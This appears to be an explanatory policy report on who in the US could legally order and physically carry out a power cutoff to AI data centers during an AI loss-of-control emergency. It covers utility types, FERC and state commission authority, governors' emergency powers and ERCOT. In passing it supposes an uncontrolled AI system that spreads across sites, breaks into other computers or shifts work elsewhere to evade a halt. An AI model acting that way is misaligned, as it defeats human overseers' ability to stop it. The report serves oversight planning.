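# Divided authority over US electric utilities as an obstacle to cutting power to AI data centers

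## Who decides whether a US data center gets electricity?

Advanced AI systems run in data centers, buildings full of specialized computer chips that use as much electricity as a town or, in the largest cases, a city. Some writers on AI emergencies list cutting the electricity as a last resort for stopping a system its developers can no longer control. About 3,000 utilities deliver electricity in the United States, and no single authority controls them all. State commissions regulate some, city councils and elected boards run others, and the federal government owns a few. Anyone who wanted a multi-site halt, which stops AI computation at several data centers at about the same time, would have to work out who can give orders to each utility and who can physically carry them out.

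Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out the proposal most explicitly. He sorts emergency responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 responses stay within a single facility and include closer monitoring, isolating the system, and switching it off at that site. Class 1 covers shutting down particular compute clusters or cloud regions and disrupting networks. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. Because that would probably interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, he reserves it for when humanity is about to lose its ability to act at all. Cutting power to a list of data centers doesn't fit neatly into either Class 1 or Class 2, because the target belongs to Class 1 and the method to Class 2, though it would disrupt far less than blacking out a country. Gruetzemacher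 also doubts that the case would come up often, because he thinks an incident that has spread beyond one data center has probably spread well beyond two or three.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, are more hopeful about data centers, calling shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the AI remains inside them. They are unsure that shutdown is feasible at all once the AI has spread to personal computers, and they raise blacking out parts of the grid only as a research topic, alongside electromagnetic-pulse weapons. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the plainest version of the data-center measure, which is to unplug the site from both its primary and backup power supplies and accept that any other computing in the building stops too.

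Neither Gruetzemacher nor Barnett and colleagues name the American office that would give the order. Gruetzemacher wants "the highest level of political authorization" for Class 2, and Barnett and colleagues write of "authorities". Two planning documents from 2025 call for the preparation that such an order would need. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge developers to prepare rapid and flexible containment measures, and note that no clear threshold exists for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety group Apollo Research, ask for "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans". In *Infinite Potential*, also from RAND, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour exercise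 four times, with players acting as a National Security Council committee during a cyberattack that turns out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. The players wanted a plan to find compromised systems, track them and shut them down, but said the United States had neither done the thinking nor built the capabilities for one.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, lists what developers would have to be able to do to their own systems under the bill: stop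 a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. Cutting the power matters mainly when the developer can't or won't do these things, and the secretary would then depend on whoever controls the electricity supply.

Perez, a law professor, surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none of the American ones settles how to stop a running AI system. When the government wanted to restrict two models from the developer Anthropic in June 2026, it used an export-control directive barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. For now, an order to cut electricity would similarly have to rely on laws that legislators wrote for the electricity business.

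### From the power plant to the server hall

Utilities own some power plants, independent producers that sell only in bulk own others, and cities, cooperatives and federal agencies own the rest. The owner's staff run the plant and adjust its output on instructions from a regional control room. Ordering a plant to stop is a poor way to cut power to a data center, because every plant on an interconnected grid feeds the same network and the others make up the loss. The exception is on-site generation, meaning a power plant at or beside the data center that routinely supplies it without the public grid. In that case, the people who run the plant may be the only ones who can cut the supply, because the power does not pass through the utility's switches.

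High-voltage transmission lines carry the power across the region. Utilities own most of them, and transmission-only companies and a few federal agencies own others. In much of the country, the owners let a grid operator direct their lines. Grid operators, such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic states, MISO in the Midwest and ERCOT in Texas, run regional transmission grids and power markets. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes the regional transmission organizations among these operators as private nonprofits through which utilities jointly manage the grid. PJM does not own the lines. Its dispatchers tell a line owner's control room what they want, and that control room does the switching.

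At a substation, transformers lower the voltage, and circuit breakers (switches strong enough to interrupt the full current) can isolate one line or one customer from the rest. A small data center shares a substation with its neighbors and takes power from the local distribution network. A large one often has its own substation, fed by two or more transmission lines, and either the utility or the data center company may own the equipment inside. A contract specifies where the utility's property ends. Utility staff can open most of the breakers on their side remotely, from a control room that may be hours away by car. To cut off the site, they would have to open the breaker on every line into it. If the data center has its own substation, cutting it off doesn't interrupt power to anyone else.

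Past the contract point, the data center's own staff are in charge. They have their own breakers and could shut the site down without the utility's help. If the utility opens its breakers, batteries take over at once and generators, usually diesel, start soon afterwards, so the computing continues. Stopping it would still require someone to shut down the generators or cut off their fuel.

AI developers often rent computing from cloud companies, which sometimes rent their buildings from landlords. A data center's utility account may therefore be in the name of a company that an emergency official has never heard of, and the utility ordinarily has no reason to know which AI models run in which building.

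Control over a data center's power can be split among several parties, as it is at Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis in 2024. Memphis Light, Gas and Water, a city utility, delivers grid power that it buys from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that generates and transmits it. xAI also installed its own gas turbines. An order to any one of the three would leave at least one other party to deal with.

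### The four kinds of utility

The company or agency that delivers the power, and so controls the last breakers before the customer's property, belongs to one of four kinds.

| Kind of utility | Owner | Who normally decides its retail rates and service | Number | Rough share of US retail sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-owned | Private shareholders | The state commission | 168 | Half |
| Cooperative | Its customers | A board that the customers elect | 812 | 13 percent |
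| Municipal and other public power | A city, local district or state | A city council or local board | 1,958 | 15 percent |
| Federal | The US government | TVA's board, or a federal administrator | 5 main ones | 1 percent |

The counts for investor-owned utilities, cooperatives and public power are for 2017 and come from the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics office. The shares are rounded. Competitive retailers make most of the remaining fifth of sales. In Texas and more than a dozen other states, at least some customers can buy electricity from a retailer that owns no wires, while the local utility still delivers it. An order that applied only to the retailer would end the customer's contract without cutting off the power.

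Investor-owned utilities are few and large, and in 2017 they delivered power to 72 percent of all customers. A state commission (called the public utility or public service commission) regulates their rates and terms of service in the state where they operate. Many of these utilities belong to holding companies that span several states, so one parent company may deal with half a dozen regulators.

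Cooperatives mostly date from the rural electrification programs of the 1930s, when private companies would not run lines to farms. Many own only local distribution lines and buy their power from a larger cooperative that runs power plants and transmission lines. Municipal utilities range from a small town's electric department to the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power, and "public power" also covers public utility districts and state-owned utilities. The federal group consists of TVA and four power marketing administrations, the best known being Bonneville in the Pacific Northwest. They sell mainly to other utilities, so their small share of retail sales understates their importance. They own a large part of the grid in the Southeast and Northwest.

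These proportions can mislead anyone planning a halt, because data centers are not distributed the way households are. An order that bound every investor-owned utility would cover most American households, but not necessarily the same share of data centers. In Northern Virginia, the largest data center cluster in the world, an investor-owned utility (Dominion Energy) and a cooperative (the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative) both serve data centers, sometimes within the same county. Even an order that covered most data centers may achieve little if operators, or the AI system itself, can move work to sites that still have power.

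### How the Federal Power Act divides authority

Electricity began as a local business. During the First World War, factories in Pittsburgh and around Niagara Falls ran short of power, and the War Industries Board, which coordinated military purchasing, asked Congress to let the president take central control of the country's existing electric infrastructure. Klass and Owen recount that the bill did not pass. The states kept regulating electricity through commissions that set the prices of private monopolies, which worked well enough while a utility made and sold its power inside one state.

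By the 1920s many utilities sold power across state lines. A Rhode Island company, Narragansett, had agreed to sell power for twenty years at a fixed price to a company in Attleboro, Massachusetts. When Narragansett began to lose money on the deal, the Rhode Island commission raised the rate. The Supreme Court struck down the increase in 1927 in *Public Utilities Commission v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Co.* It held that neither the seller's state nor the buyer's could set the price of an interstate sale between utilities. Only Congress could, and because it had passed no law to do so, no one regulated wholesale power that crossed a state line.

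Congress filled the gap in 1935, in amendments to what is now the Federal Power Act. Attleboro was one cause, and Klass and Owen also point to the growth of interconnected grids and the market power of private utilities. The Federal Power Commission, which until then had dealt with hydroelectric dams, gained authority over interstate transmission of electricity and interstate wholesale sales, meaning sales for resale. It had to keep rates for both "just and reasonable". The states kept authority over retail sales (sales to the customer who uses the power), local distribution, and where to build power plants and transmission lines.

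In 1977 Congress broke up the commission. The new Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) took over regulating the grid and wholesale rates. Other functions, including the emergency power in section 202(c), went to the energy secretary at the new Department of Energy (DOE). FERC's five members serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can be from one party. FERC acts by majority vote, while the secretary is a single official who works for the president.

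When an Ohio data center's utility buys electricity in PJM's market, FERC regulates that purchase, because it is a wholesale sale, and the use of the transmission line that brings the power in. Ohio's commission regulates the utility's sale to the data center, because it is a retail sale. Even a data center that uses a gigawatt is a retail customer, as a household is, because it consumes the electricity it buys. In 2025, DOE proposed that FERC regulate how customers above 20 megawatts connect to the transmission grid. This would shift part of the boundary between federal and state authority, but authority over connecting customers is not the same as authority to cut them off.

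Congress also left large gaps in federal authority. It exempted most public bodies and cooperatives from most of FERC's authority, and most of Texas has a separate grid that lies largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Klass and Owen note that before the Second World War, some utilities carefully avoided interstate sales to stay out of federal regulation.

### Who operates the grid

Organizations separate from these regulators run the grid. They keep supply and demand matched from second to second, as an alternating-current network requires.

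A balancing authority keeps generation and demand equal within a defined area and helps hold the frequency of the wider network steady. The United States has more than sixty. In some regions the balancing authority is a grid operator like PJM or MISO; elsewhere it is a single large utility or a federal agency such as TVA or Bonneville. Transmission operators run the lines in their own territory. A reliability coordinator oversees both across a wide area and has the highest operating authority there. It can instruct them to change flows, start plants or shed load, which means disconnecting customers to keep the grid stable. They must comply unless the instruction is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. One organization can hold several of these roles, as ERCOT does in Texas.

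The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards under FERC's oversight. Congress made these standards mandatory in 2005, so a reliability coordinator's instructions have legal force.

The United States has only about a dozen reliability coordinators, and each can have customers disconnected quickly, but only to protect the grid. A coordinator ordering load shedding typically specifies an amount and an area. The utility then chooses which customers lose power, using plans it drew up beforehand. Those plans usually spare hospitals and similar facilities and rotate the outage among the remaining customers. A dangerous AI model in a data center that draws power smoothly does not threaten grid stability. If anything, a coordinator would worry about the sudden loss of several hundred megawatts of demand if the data center were disconnected.

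Different bodies hold legal authority over a customer and operating control of the grid. A state commission can regulate how a utility treats a data center but does not operate breakers, while a reliability coordinator can have breakers opened but has no authority over a customer's conduct. Federal emergency orders also rely on utilities to carry them out. In May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, to keep open a coal plant that was about to retire. According to Klass and Owen, the company had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices to comply. Disconnecting a customer is much less work, but whoever ordered it would still depend on a utility to do it.

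Perez's study of AI incidents draws a similar distinction between lacking the authority to stop a system and lacking the technology. Using two language models to code reports of AI harm, he found 632 cases in which nobody stopped the system and the means of stopping it was missing. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of them, and technology in 126. Among autonomous systems, however, 30 of 35 lacked the technology. Those were mostly vehicles and robots, and Perez warns that his sorting by autonomy is the least reliable part of the coding, so the figure is weak evidence about a rogue model in a data center. Cutting electricity looks more like his larger group, because the breakers already exist. Gruetzemacher hopes that all large-scale power distribution will keep a human-controlled physical shutoff, which is mostly how substations already work.

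If a federal official phoned a utility's control room and asked the dispatcher to cut power to a data center, the dispatcher could do it within minutes. But dispatchers take instructions from their own management and from the reliability coordinator. The utility also owes the data center service, and if the utility is investor-owned, a state commission has approved the terms. If the official has no legal power over the utility, it must either refuse an emergency request or risk a lawsuit from the data center.

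## Who could order an investor-owned utility to disconnect a data center?

Suppose the federal official calls Dominion Energy in Northern Virginia. The dispatcher's managers and lawyers would look first at the company's tariff, the document that sets out its rates and terms of service. Once Virginia's utility regulator, the State Corporation Commission, approves the tariff, it binds the company and its customers much as a regulation would, so Dominion can't invent a new reason on the spot for disconnecting a customer.

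### What a utility may do without an order

Under the Code of Virginia's *Duty to furnish adequate service at reasonable and uniform rates*, every public utility has to provide adequate service to any person or company along its lines that wants it. This duty to serve comes with the utility's monopoly. Dominion can't choose its customers because a data center in its territory can't get power over another company's wires. Virginia's legislature loosened the duty in 2026. From July 2027, a distributor may delay service if the grid lacks capacity, or to comply with connection rules from the state commission or FERC. This helps a utility with data centers waiting to connect, but gives it no evident right to cut off one that is already running.

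Dominion Energy's *Terms and Conditions* list the grounds for ending service. The company may disconnect a customer at once for taking power without paying, tampering with a meter, having unsafe wiring, or using electricity in a way that disturbs its equipment or other customers. It must give ten days' notice for an unpaid bill or a breach of the terms. A data center that pays its bills and draws power steadily gives Dominion none of these grounds, whatever its computers are doing. A workload would give Dominion grounds if its power use swung sharply enough to disturb the grid, which can happen with large AI training runs.

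Another clause comes closer. It lets Dominion switch off part of its own network, without notice or liability, if it believes in good faith that this is necessary to protect the public from war, riot, fire "or other condition beyond the reasonable control of the Company" near its live equipment. A lawyer could argue that this covers a dangerous AI system in the building next door, but that would be a stretch, because the listed conditions are all physical dangers around power lines.

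Ohio gives its utilities more discretion. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Reasons for denial or disconnection of nonresidential service* lists the only thirteen reasons for which a utility may cut off a business. One is an emergency that "may threaten the health or safety of a person" or a surrounding area, and the last is "other good cause". The code's *Notice of disconnection of nonresidential service* requires five days' written notice to a customer that breaches its contract, but none in that kind of emergency. The wording does not require the emergency to involve electricity. An Ohio utility could probably cut off a data center within minutes on its own judgment if it believed there was such an emergency.

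It would have little basis for believing that beyond a stranger's word, and a mistake could be very expensive. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Treble damages*, a utility that breaks the state's utility laws owes the injured customer three times the loss, and the customer here might be one of the largest companies in the world. The same section covers a utility that fails to do something the commission has ordered, so a commission order would shift the risk from disconnecting to refusing.

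Dominion's tariff has a simpler provision, in which the company promises to end service "whenever requested by any public authority having jurisdiction" and not to reconnect the customer until that authority agrees. The company also disclaims liability for any disconnection that follows the tariff. The clause doesn't mention a power shortage and sets no waiting period. A data center's lawyers could still argue that Dominion must wait even after an official request, because the Code of Virginia bars electric utilities from ending a customer's service without ten days' notice by mail.

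The harder problem is that the clause doesn't give anyone jurisdiction. A fire chief has it at a burning building, but a federal official worried about an AI model probably doesn't, unless some law gives that official power over the utility or its customer. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, the homeland security secretary would have power over the developer, and Dominion's lawyers would have to decide whether that power extends to a cloud company's or a landlord's electricity account.

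### What a state commission could order

State officials are the most likely to have jurisdiction over an investor-owned utility. Virginia and Ohio both have large data center clusters and are mostly or entirely in PJM's region, but their emergency laws differ considerably.

| Power | Who signs | Trigger | Must power or fuel be short? | How soon it can bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia: authorization to curtail | The commission | A utility can't supply all its customers | Yes | When the commission issues a written order |
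| Virginia: electric energy emergency | The governor | Unplanned loss of generation or transmission | Yes | On filing |
| Virginia: state of emergency | The governor | A disaster, which can be a cyber incident | No | When the governor issues it |
| Ohio: emergency orders to utilities | A commission majority | A shortage or a constraint on the grid | Yes, or a grid constraint | After a vote |
| Ohio: temporary change to rates and terms | A commission majority | Any emergency the commission judges to exist | No | After a vote |
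| Ohio: energy emergency | The governor, after consulting the commission's chair | An energy shortage that threatens health, safety or welfare | Yes | On filing |

Meeting-notice rules would not delay either commission for long. Ohio's open-meetings law normally requires 24 hours' notice of a special meeting, but it waives this in an emergency that needs immediate action, as long as the members who call the meeting alert the news media at once. Virginia's commissioners act much like judges and can issue a written order without holding a public meeting. Both commissions are limited instead by the circumstances in which they can order a disconnection.

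The Code of Virginia's *Commission may authorize action by public utility in time of emergency* lets the state's commission act when a utility can't meet its customers' usual needs because of strikes, accidents, lack of fuel "or for any other reason". The last phrase allows for other causes of a shortage, but there still has to be a shortage. The commission also only authorizes the utility to act, so the utility has to want to.

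The shortage that lawmakers and regulators had in mind in the 1970s was a shortage of coal. The United Mine Workers, the coal miners' union, went on strike in December 1977 and stayed out until late March. As coal piles shrank, utilities in Indiana and elsewhere in the Midwest made compulsory cuts to the power they supplied to businesses. The Virginia Administrative Code's *Virginia electric energy emergency conservation plan* took effect on February 22, 1978, in the twelfth week of the strike, and it is still in force. Its five steps depend on how many days of fuel a utility has left:

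- At 50 and 40 days, the utility saves fuel, appeals to the public to use less, and cuts back customers on interruptible contracts, who have agreed to lose power when supply is short.
- At 30 days, it seeks permission to hold industrial and commercial customers to about 90 percent of what they used in the same month a year earlier.
- At 25 days, the limit drops to about 70 percent.
- At 15 days, businesses get only enough to protect human life and their own physical plant.

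A customer that goes over its allotment gets a warning, and after 24 hours' written notice the utility may disconnect it until the emergency ends.

This is a precedent for part of what a halt would need, because it shows that a state can force businesses to use less electricity for the public's sake and cut off those that refuse. It fits poorly in other ways. The plan spreads the cut across thousands of businesses, while a halt would cut off a few completely. The utility checks compliance afterward against the previous year's bills, which a new data center wouldn't have. Even the most severe step leaves a site enough power to protect its equipment, and an operator would surely argue that this includes power for cooling and perhaps for the servers.

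Ohio adopted its own version three months after the miners went back to work. Under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Fuel Emergency* rules, once an emergency is declared, utilities first seek voluntary savings of at least 25 percent of "nonpriority" use, meaning electricity not needed for public health, safety or the protection of property. The governor may then order mandatory curtailment after consulting the commission and the grid operator. The list of priority uses includes telephone and broadcasting facilities but not data centers, although the commission can add similar facilities. The minimum power needed to protect a building's equipment also counts as priority use for any customer.

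The Ohio commission can also order utilities to take specific actions before or during an emergency under the Ohio Administrative Code's *Emergency Reporting by Electric Utilities*, but that chapter is about shortages and overloaded equipment. The commission's broadest power is in the Ohio Revised Code's *Power to amend, alter, or suspend schedule of rates*. When the commission itself judges that an emergency exists, it may temporarily change a utility's rates, schedules or orders to prevent injury to the public. Its five commissioners could try to use this power to add a tariff term requiring a utility to disconnect named sites. That would be a novel use of a power over prices and terms, and the data center's owner would immediately challenge it in court.

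### What a governor could order

A governor can act alone, and in Ohio the governor's emergency powers, once available, are well suited to halting a data center. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Governor's Emergency Powers* lets the governor restrict the energy consumption of industrial and commercial establishments. Such an order would apply directly to the data center, and it should also cover power from the center's own generators, which a utility cannot shut off. Orders bind as soon as the governor issues them, and the attorney general can ask a court to enforce them immediately, without notifying the other side first. A first violation is only a minor misdemeanor unless it was deliberate, so the court order would probably matter more than the penalty.

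The governor must first find, under the Ohio Revised Code's *Rules for energy emergencies*, that "an energy shortage" threatens residents so imminently that the state has to act at once. The written declaration must state which fuels or forms of energy are critically short. That finding might be true on a hot afternoon. PJM expects data centers to add heavily to demand, and White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* reports that PJM projects 30 gigawatts of new demand by 2030. But on a mild October night, a governor who wanted to stop an AI model would have to declare a shortage that didn't exist, and a judge could check the declaration against the grid operator's data.

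Virginia's laws on electricity emergencies are even less useful, because legislators wrote them to keep the power on rather than to disconnect customers. The Code of Virginia's *Electric energy emergencies* lets a governor faced with storm damage or sabotage order power plants to run, for up to thirty days at a time, and ask the energy secretary to use section 202(c). The Code of Virginia's *Duty of Governor when there is threat of curtailment*, which dates from 1952, lets the governor take possession of a utility to prevent a dangerous interruption of service.

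The state's general disaster law, the *Emergency Services and Disaster Law* in the Code of Virginia, is much more promising. It counts "cyber incidents" as disasters and defines them as events on or through a computer network that actually or imminently jeopardize computers, networks or the information on them. An AI system that was breaking into other companies' machines would fit that definition closely. The definition would fit less well if the model were still inside its developer's data center and researchers feared it because of how it had behaved in tests. The governor would then have to argue that the danger to other computers was already imminent.

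The Code of Virginia's *Powers and duties of Governor* lets the governor control, restrict or regulate the use and distribution of "food, fuel, clothing and other commodities, materials, goods, services and resources" during an emergency. The list doesn't name electricity, but electricity easily counts as a commodity, a service or a resource. The list does name fuel, so one order could also cover the diesel in a data center's backup generators. However, a data center's lawyers would cite the next phrase, "under any state or federal emergency services programs", to argue that the governor can ration supplies within a relief program but can't shut down a private company. The state could reply that the same paragraph empowers the governor to issue whatever orders are necessary for the purposes of the law, which include protecting the public from sabotage and other hostile action.

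The orders have the force of law, and the governor can make violating one a crime. An order would give Dominion the public authority its tariff calls for and protect it from damages. On paper, this is the quickest lawful route in either state because it needs only the governor's signature and doesn't require a power shortage, but it is untested for this purpose. An order lapses after 45 days unless the legislature acts, so the governor alone could not sustain a halt for long. Virginia could rehearse a halt in the statewide disaster drill that the governor must hold every year, in which utilities have to take part.

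All of these powers apply only within the state. Cutting power to a company that trained a model in Ohio and ran copies of it in Virginia would require orders from two governors, and one of them would have to cite an energy shortage as grounds.

### FERC's claim over large connections

A single federal regulator with power over every large data center would remove the problem of divided authority. DOE came close to asking for one in October 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a proposal on connecting customers above 20 megawatts. Under the proposal, FERC would standardize the deposits that customers pay, study new data centers together with new power plants, and charge each customer the full cost of the grid upgrades it required. FERC had historically stayed away from customer connections, according to White & Case, and state regulators objected to the proposal.

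Wilson and Li (2026), in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*, set out DOE's legal case. DOE argued that connecting a very large customer to the grid is much the same as connecting a power plant, which FERC already regulates. It also argued that large connections directly affect wholesale rates, and that the customers are in effect requesting transmission service, which is under federal jurisdiction. DOE maintained that regulating these connections would not affect the states' authority over retail sales or where companies build.

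FERC dealt first with data centers beside power plants. In December 2025 it issued an order to PJM on co-location, in which a data center connects on the power plant's side of the plant's link to the grid. FERC held that the link stays under federal regulation even when the plant feeds a data center next door, and it directed PJM to create new kinds of transmission service for such customers. The states kept their authority over the terms of retail sales, who may sell to retail customers, and siting.

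On June 18, 2026, FERC responded to DOE's proposal with separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates (PJM, MISO, SPP and the operators in California, New York and New England) rather than a national rule. Each had sixty days to justify its existing rules for large loads or propose new ones. FERC defined a large load as a customer of 50 megawatts or more connecting above 69 kilovolts, a higher threshold than DOE's. Together these regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. Most of Texas is outside them, as are utilities in much of the Southeast and West, but FERC left DOE's proposal open and could still act there.

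Wilson and Li think that separate orders to organizations already under FERC's authority will be harder for states to overturn than a national rule. The lawyers disagree somewhat about how much authority FERC claimed. Wilson and Li consider the orders FERC's clearest statement of its jurisdiction yet, because it asserted exclusive authority over transmission service for large loads, the studies that precede it, and the cost of upgrades. White & Case emphasize that FERC "expressly declined to assert any new jurisdiction" over the connections. Both descriptions can be true, because FERC claimed authority over the service that carries power to the customer but not over the customer's own connection. Sorg and Paullin (2026) reported in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the Trump administration had wanted FERC to claim more.

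The commissioners disagreed about stopping there. Judy Chang hoped that the narrower approach would reassure the states and invited them to object if it didn't. David LaCerte warned that FERC would use its full authority over transmission "if our hand is forced". Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* that LaCerte also said FERC would impose solutions on grid operators that failed to find their own.

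Five grid operators responded to FERC with proposed rules in mid-November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study requests from large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review. The others focused on flexible demand, customers that bring their own generating capacity, and making costs public (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). The rules would change how a data center gets power and who pays for it.

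### Connecting a data center and switching it off

FERC has ordered grid operators and line owners to address equipment, paid for by the customer, that lets the line owner disconnect a large customer remotely. A 2025 Texas law already has a similar requirement for new large loads. FERC also asked for live data on how much power each customer is drawing. If operators adopt both, a control room could open the breakers at a new data center and immediately see that its grid supply had stopped.

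A utility that has the switch doesn't necessarily have the right to use it. FERC wants this equipment in order to protect the grid, and the agreements that govern it will presumably limit its use to grid problems. The same goes for the flexible services that FERC encouraged, under which a data center could connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is strained. A customer that signs up for such a service has consented to curtailment during a heat wave, but not to curtailment because a government official distrusts its AI model.

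The Supreme Court has let FERC influence retail customers' demand through the wholesale market. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), it upheld FERC's rules on how much wholesale markets pay customers for using less power. Those customers volunteered, and FERC has drawn back from compelling customers to use less. In October 2026 it rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large loads that didn't come with matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

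That decision is the best evidence of where federal authority over a customer's supply currently ends. PJM wanted to curtail these customers because it was worried about running short of power, a concern at the core of FERC's work. A plan to curtail a data center because of what it computes would have a much weaker case. The decision doesn't settle the matter permanently, because FERC also objected to treating one group of customers differently, and a plan without that flaw might do better. But FERC has not claimed the power to order a utility to stop serving a retail customer, and its regulatory process is too slow for an emergency. Thirteen months after DOE made its proposal, the grid operators had only just filed their new rules, and other parties still had thirty days to comment.

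## What can Texas and the federal government order on the ERCOT grid?

FERC's June 2026 orders on large customers went to six grid operators but not to ERCOT, which handles about 90 percent of Texas's electricity demand, according to *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026). Developers are building some of the largest AI data centers in the country on ERCOT's grid. Federal authority is weaker there than almost anywhere else, but state authority is less divided because the Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUCT) oversees one grid operator, whose instructions bind investor-owned, cooperative and city utilities.

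### Why FERC has so little authority over ERCOT

Under the Federal Power Act, electricity counts as interstate if it leaves one state and someone uses it in another. After 1935, the big Texas utilities stayed outside the act's jurisdiction by keeping their lines and sales within the state.

The Texas grid must be almost completely isolated to stay largely outside federal regulation, because power from every plant on an alternating-current network mixes. In *Federal Power Commission v. Florida Power & Light Co.* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a Florida company came under federal regulation even though none of its lines left the state, because its power mingled with that of a neighbor that sent power to Georgia. By the same logic, one alternating-current line from Texas into Oklahoma could bring the whole Texas grid under federal regulation.

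One night in May 1976, West Texas Utilities sent power into Oklahoma for a few hours and then told the other Texas utilities. Its parent company also owned utilities outside Texas and wanted to run them all as one system. The companies serving Dallas and Houston promptly cut their connections to West Texas Utilities, and years of litigation followed. In 1978, Congress let federal regulators order utilities to connect with one another and provided that obeying such an order would not bring a utility under the regulators' general jurisdiction. FERC later ordered two links between ERCOT and the eastern grid on those terms. Together they can carry about 800 megawatts, less than a single large AI campus can use.

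ERCOT's exemption is therefore a choice Congress made, and Congress could reverse it. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to a developer in Texas as it would anywhere else. Until Congress acts, the main federal electricity powers that cover ERCOT are these:

- **Reliability standards.** NERC's standards apply throughout the 48 contiguous states, and a regional body called the Texas Reliability Entity monitors compliance in ERCOT.
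- **Connection orders.** FERC can order a utility to connect to another utility or carry its power, usually after an application and a hearing.
- **Emergency orders.** The energy secretary can use section 202(c) in Texas, and did so in February 2021 and again in January 2026.
- **Grid security emergencies.** If the president declares that an attack or a solar storm threatens the grid, the secretary can order measures to protect it.

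Officials could issue an instruction within hours only under the emergency powers. FERC and NERC can fine a company for breaking a reliability standard, but a fine doesn't itself cut power to a data center.

Some of Texas is not on the ERCOT grid. El Paso belongs to the western grid, much of the Panhandle and the northeast to SPP, and the area around Beaumont to MISO. In these places, FERC and the PUCT divide authority much as FERC and Ohio's commission do. Meta is building a data center in El Paso that it plans to expand to a gigawatt, and ERCOT's instructions would have no effect there.

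### What ERCOT did in February 2021

ERCOT is a nonprofit corporation that, like PJM, relies on transmission operators, such as Oncor around Dallas and CenterPoint in Houston, to open the breakers. The Texas Utilities Code requires city utilities and cooperatives to follow ERCOT's rules too. The governor appoints the commissioners of the PUCT, which has complete authority over ERCOT's operations. ERCOT is also less exposed to lawsuits than a utility, because the Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that it has sovereign immunity, the state's protection against being sued for damages.

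The system's hardest test came during Winter Storm Uri. Shortly after one in the morning on February 15, 2021, as the cold shut down power plants and gas supplies, ERCOT ordered transmission operators to disconnect 1,000 megawatts of demand. More plants failed, and within about an hour the total had reached roughly 10,000 megawatts. That evening it reached 20,000, the largest deliberate load shedding in US history. The early cuts came just in time to stop a dangerous fall in the grid's frequency, which is normally 60 hertz and had spent more than four minutes below 59.4. After nine minutes below that level, power plants could have started disconnecting automatically to protect themselves, and the whole grid might have collapsed.

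ERCOT divided the cuts using a table prepared in advance, which gave each transmission operator a share based on its peak demand. Oncor took more than a third and CenterPoint about a quarter. The cooperatives and the city utilities in San Antonio and Austin also took their shares, and nobody had to ask each city council or cooperative board for permission.

Utilities usually spare critical customers and rotate the outage among the rest, but this time the cuts were so deep that some had too few circuits left to rotate. They had also set aside the circuits that would disconnect automatically if the frequency fell too far. Some homes had no power for days while others never lost it. Utilities also cut off natural gas facilities that nobody had registered as critical, which left power plants with even less fuel. At least 246 people died in the storm, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid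 Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*.

Some industrial sites kept their power while homes nearby went dark, Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told the trade publication Utility Dive. The utilities had cut power mostly by disconnecting neighborhood circuits, but the largest customers often take power directly from the transmission network. A dispatcher who followed the 2021 plans might therefore have blacked out a suburb and left a data center running.

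A multi-site halt would involve much less electricity than the 2021 cuts. Gravois (2025), in *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, reported that the large loads ERCOT had approved by May 2025 had never drawn more than 3,352 megawatts at the same time, about a sixth of the peak cut in 2021. The total has presumably grown since. In 2021 ERCOT quickly got far more demand than that off the grid, but it had never asked every utility to disconnect named customers.

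A Public Utility Commission of Texas rule now requires ERCOT to calculate how many megawatts utilities can safely rotate in an outage. The commission's *Order Granting Good Cause Exception* (2024) gave ERCOT more time to produce the figure, which was due that December.

### How Senate Bill 6 works

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), usually called Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. It provides four ways to reduce a large customer's electricity demand, and they cover different customers.

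| Provision | Customers covered | When ERCOT can use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup or curtail | New or expanded connections above 75 MW, with backup for at least half the site's demand | During an energy emergency, once market services run out | The customer runs its generators or uses less power |
| Disconnection equipment | Transmission-voltage customers connected after December 31, 2025 | During firm load shedding | The utility curtails the customer |
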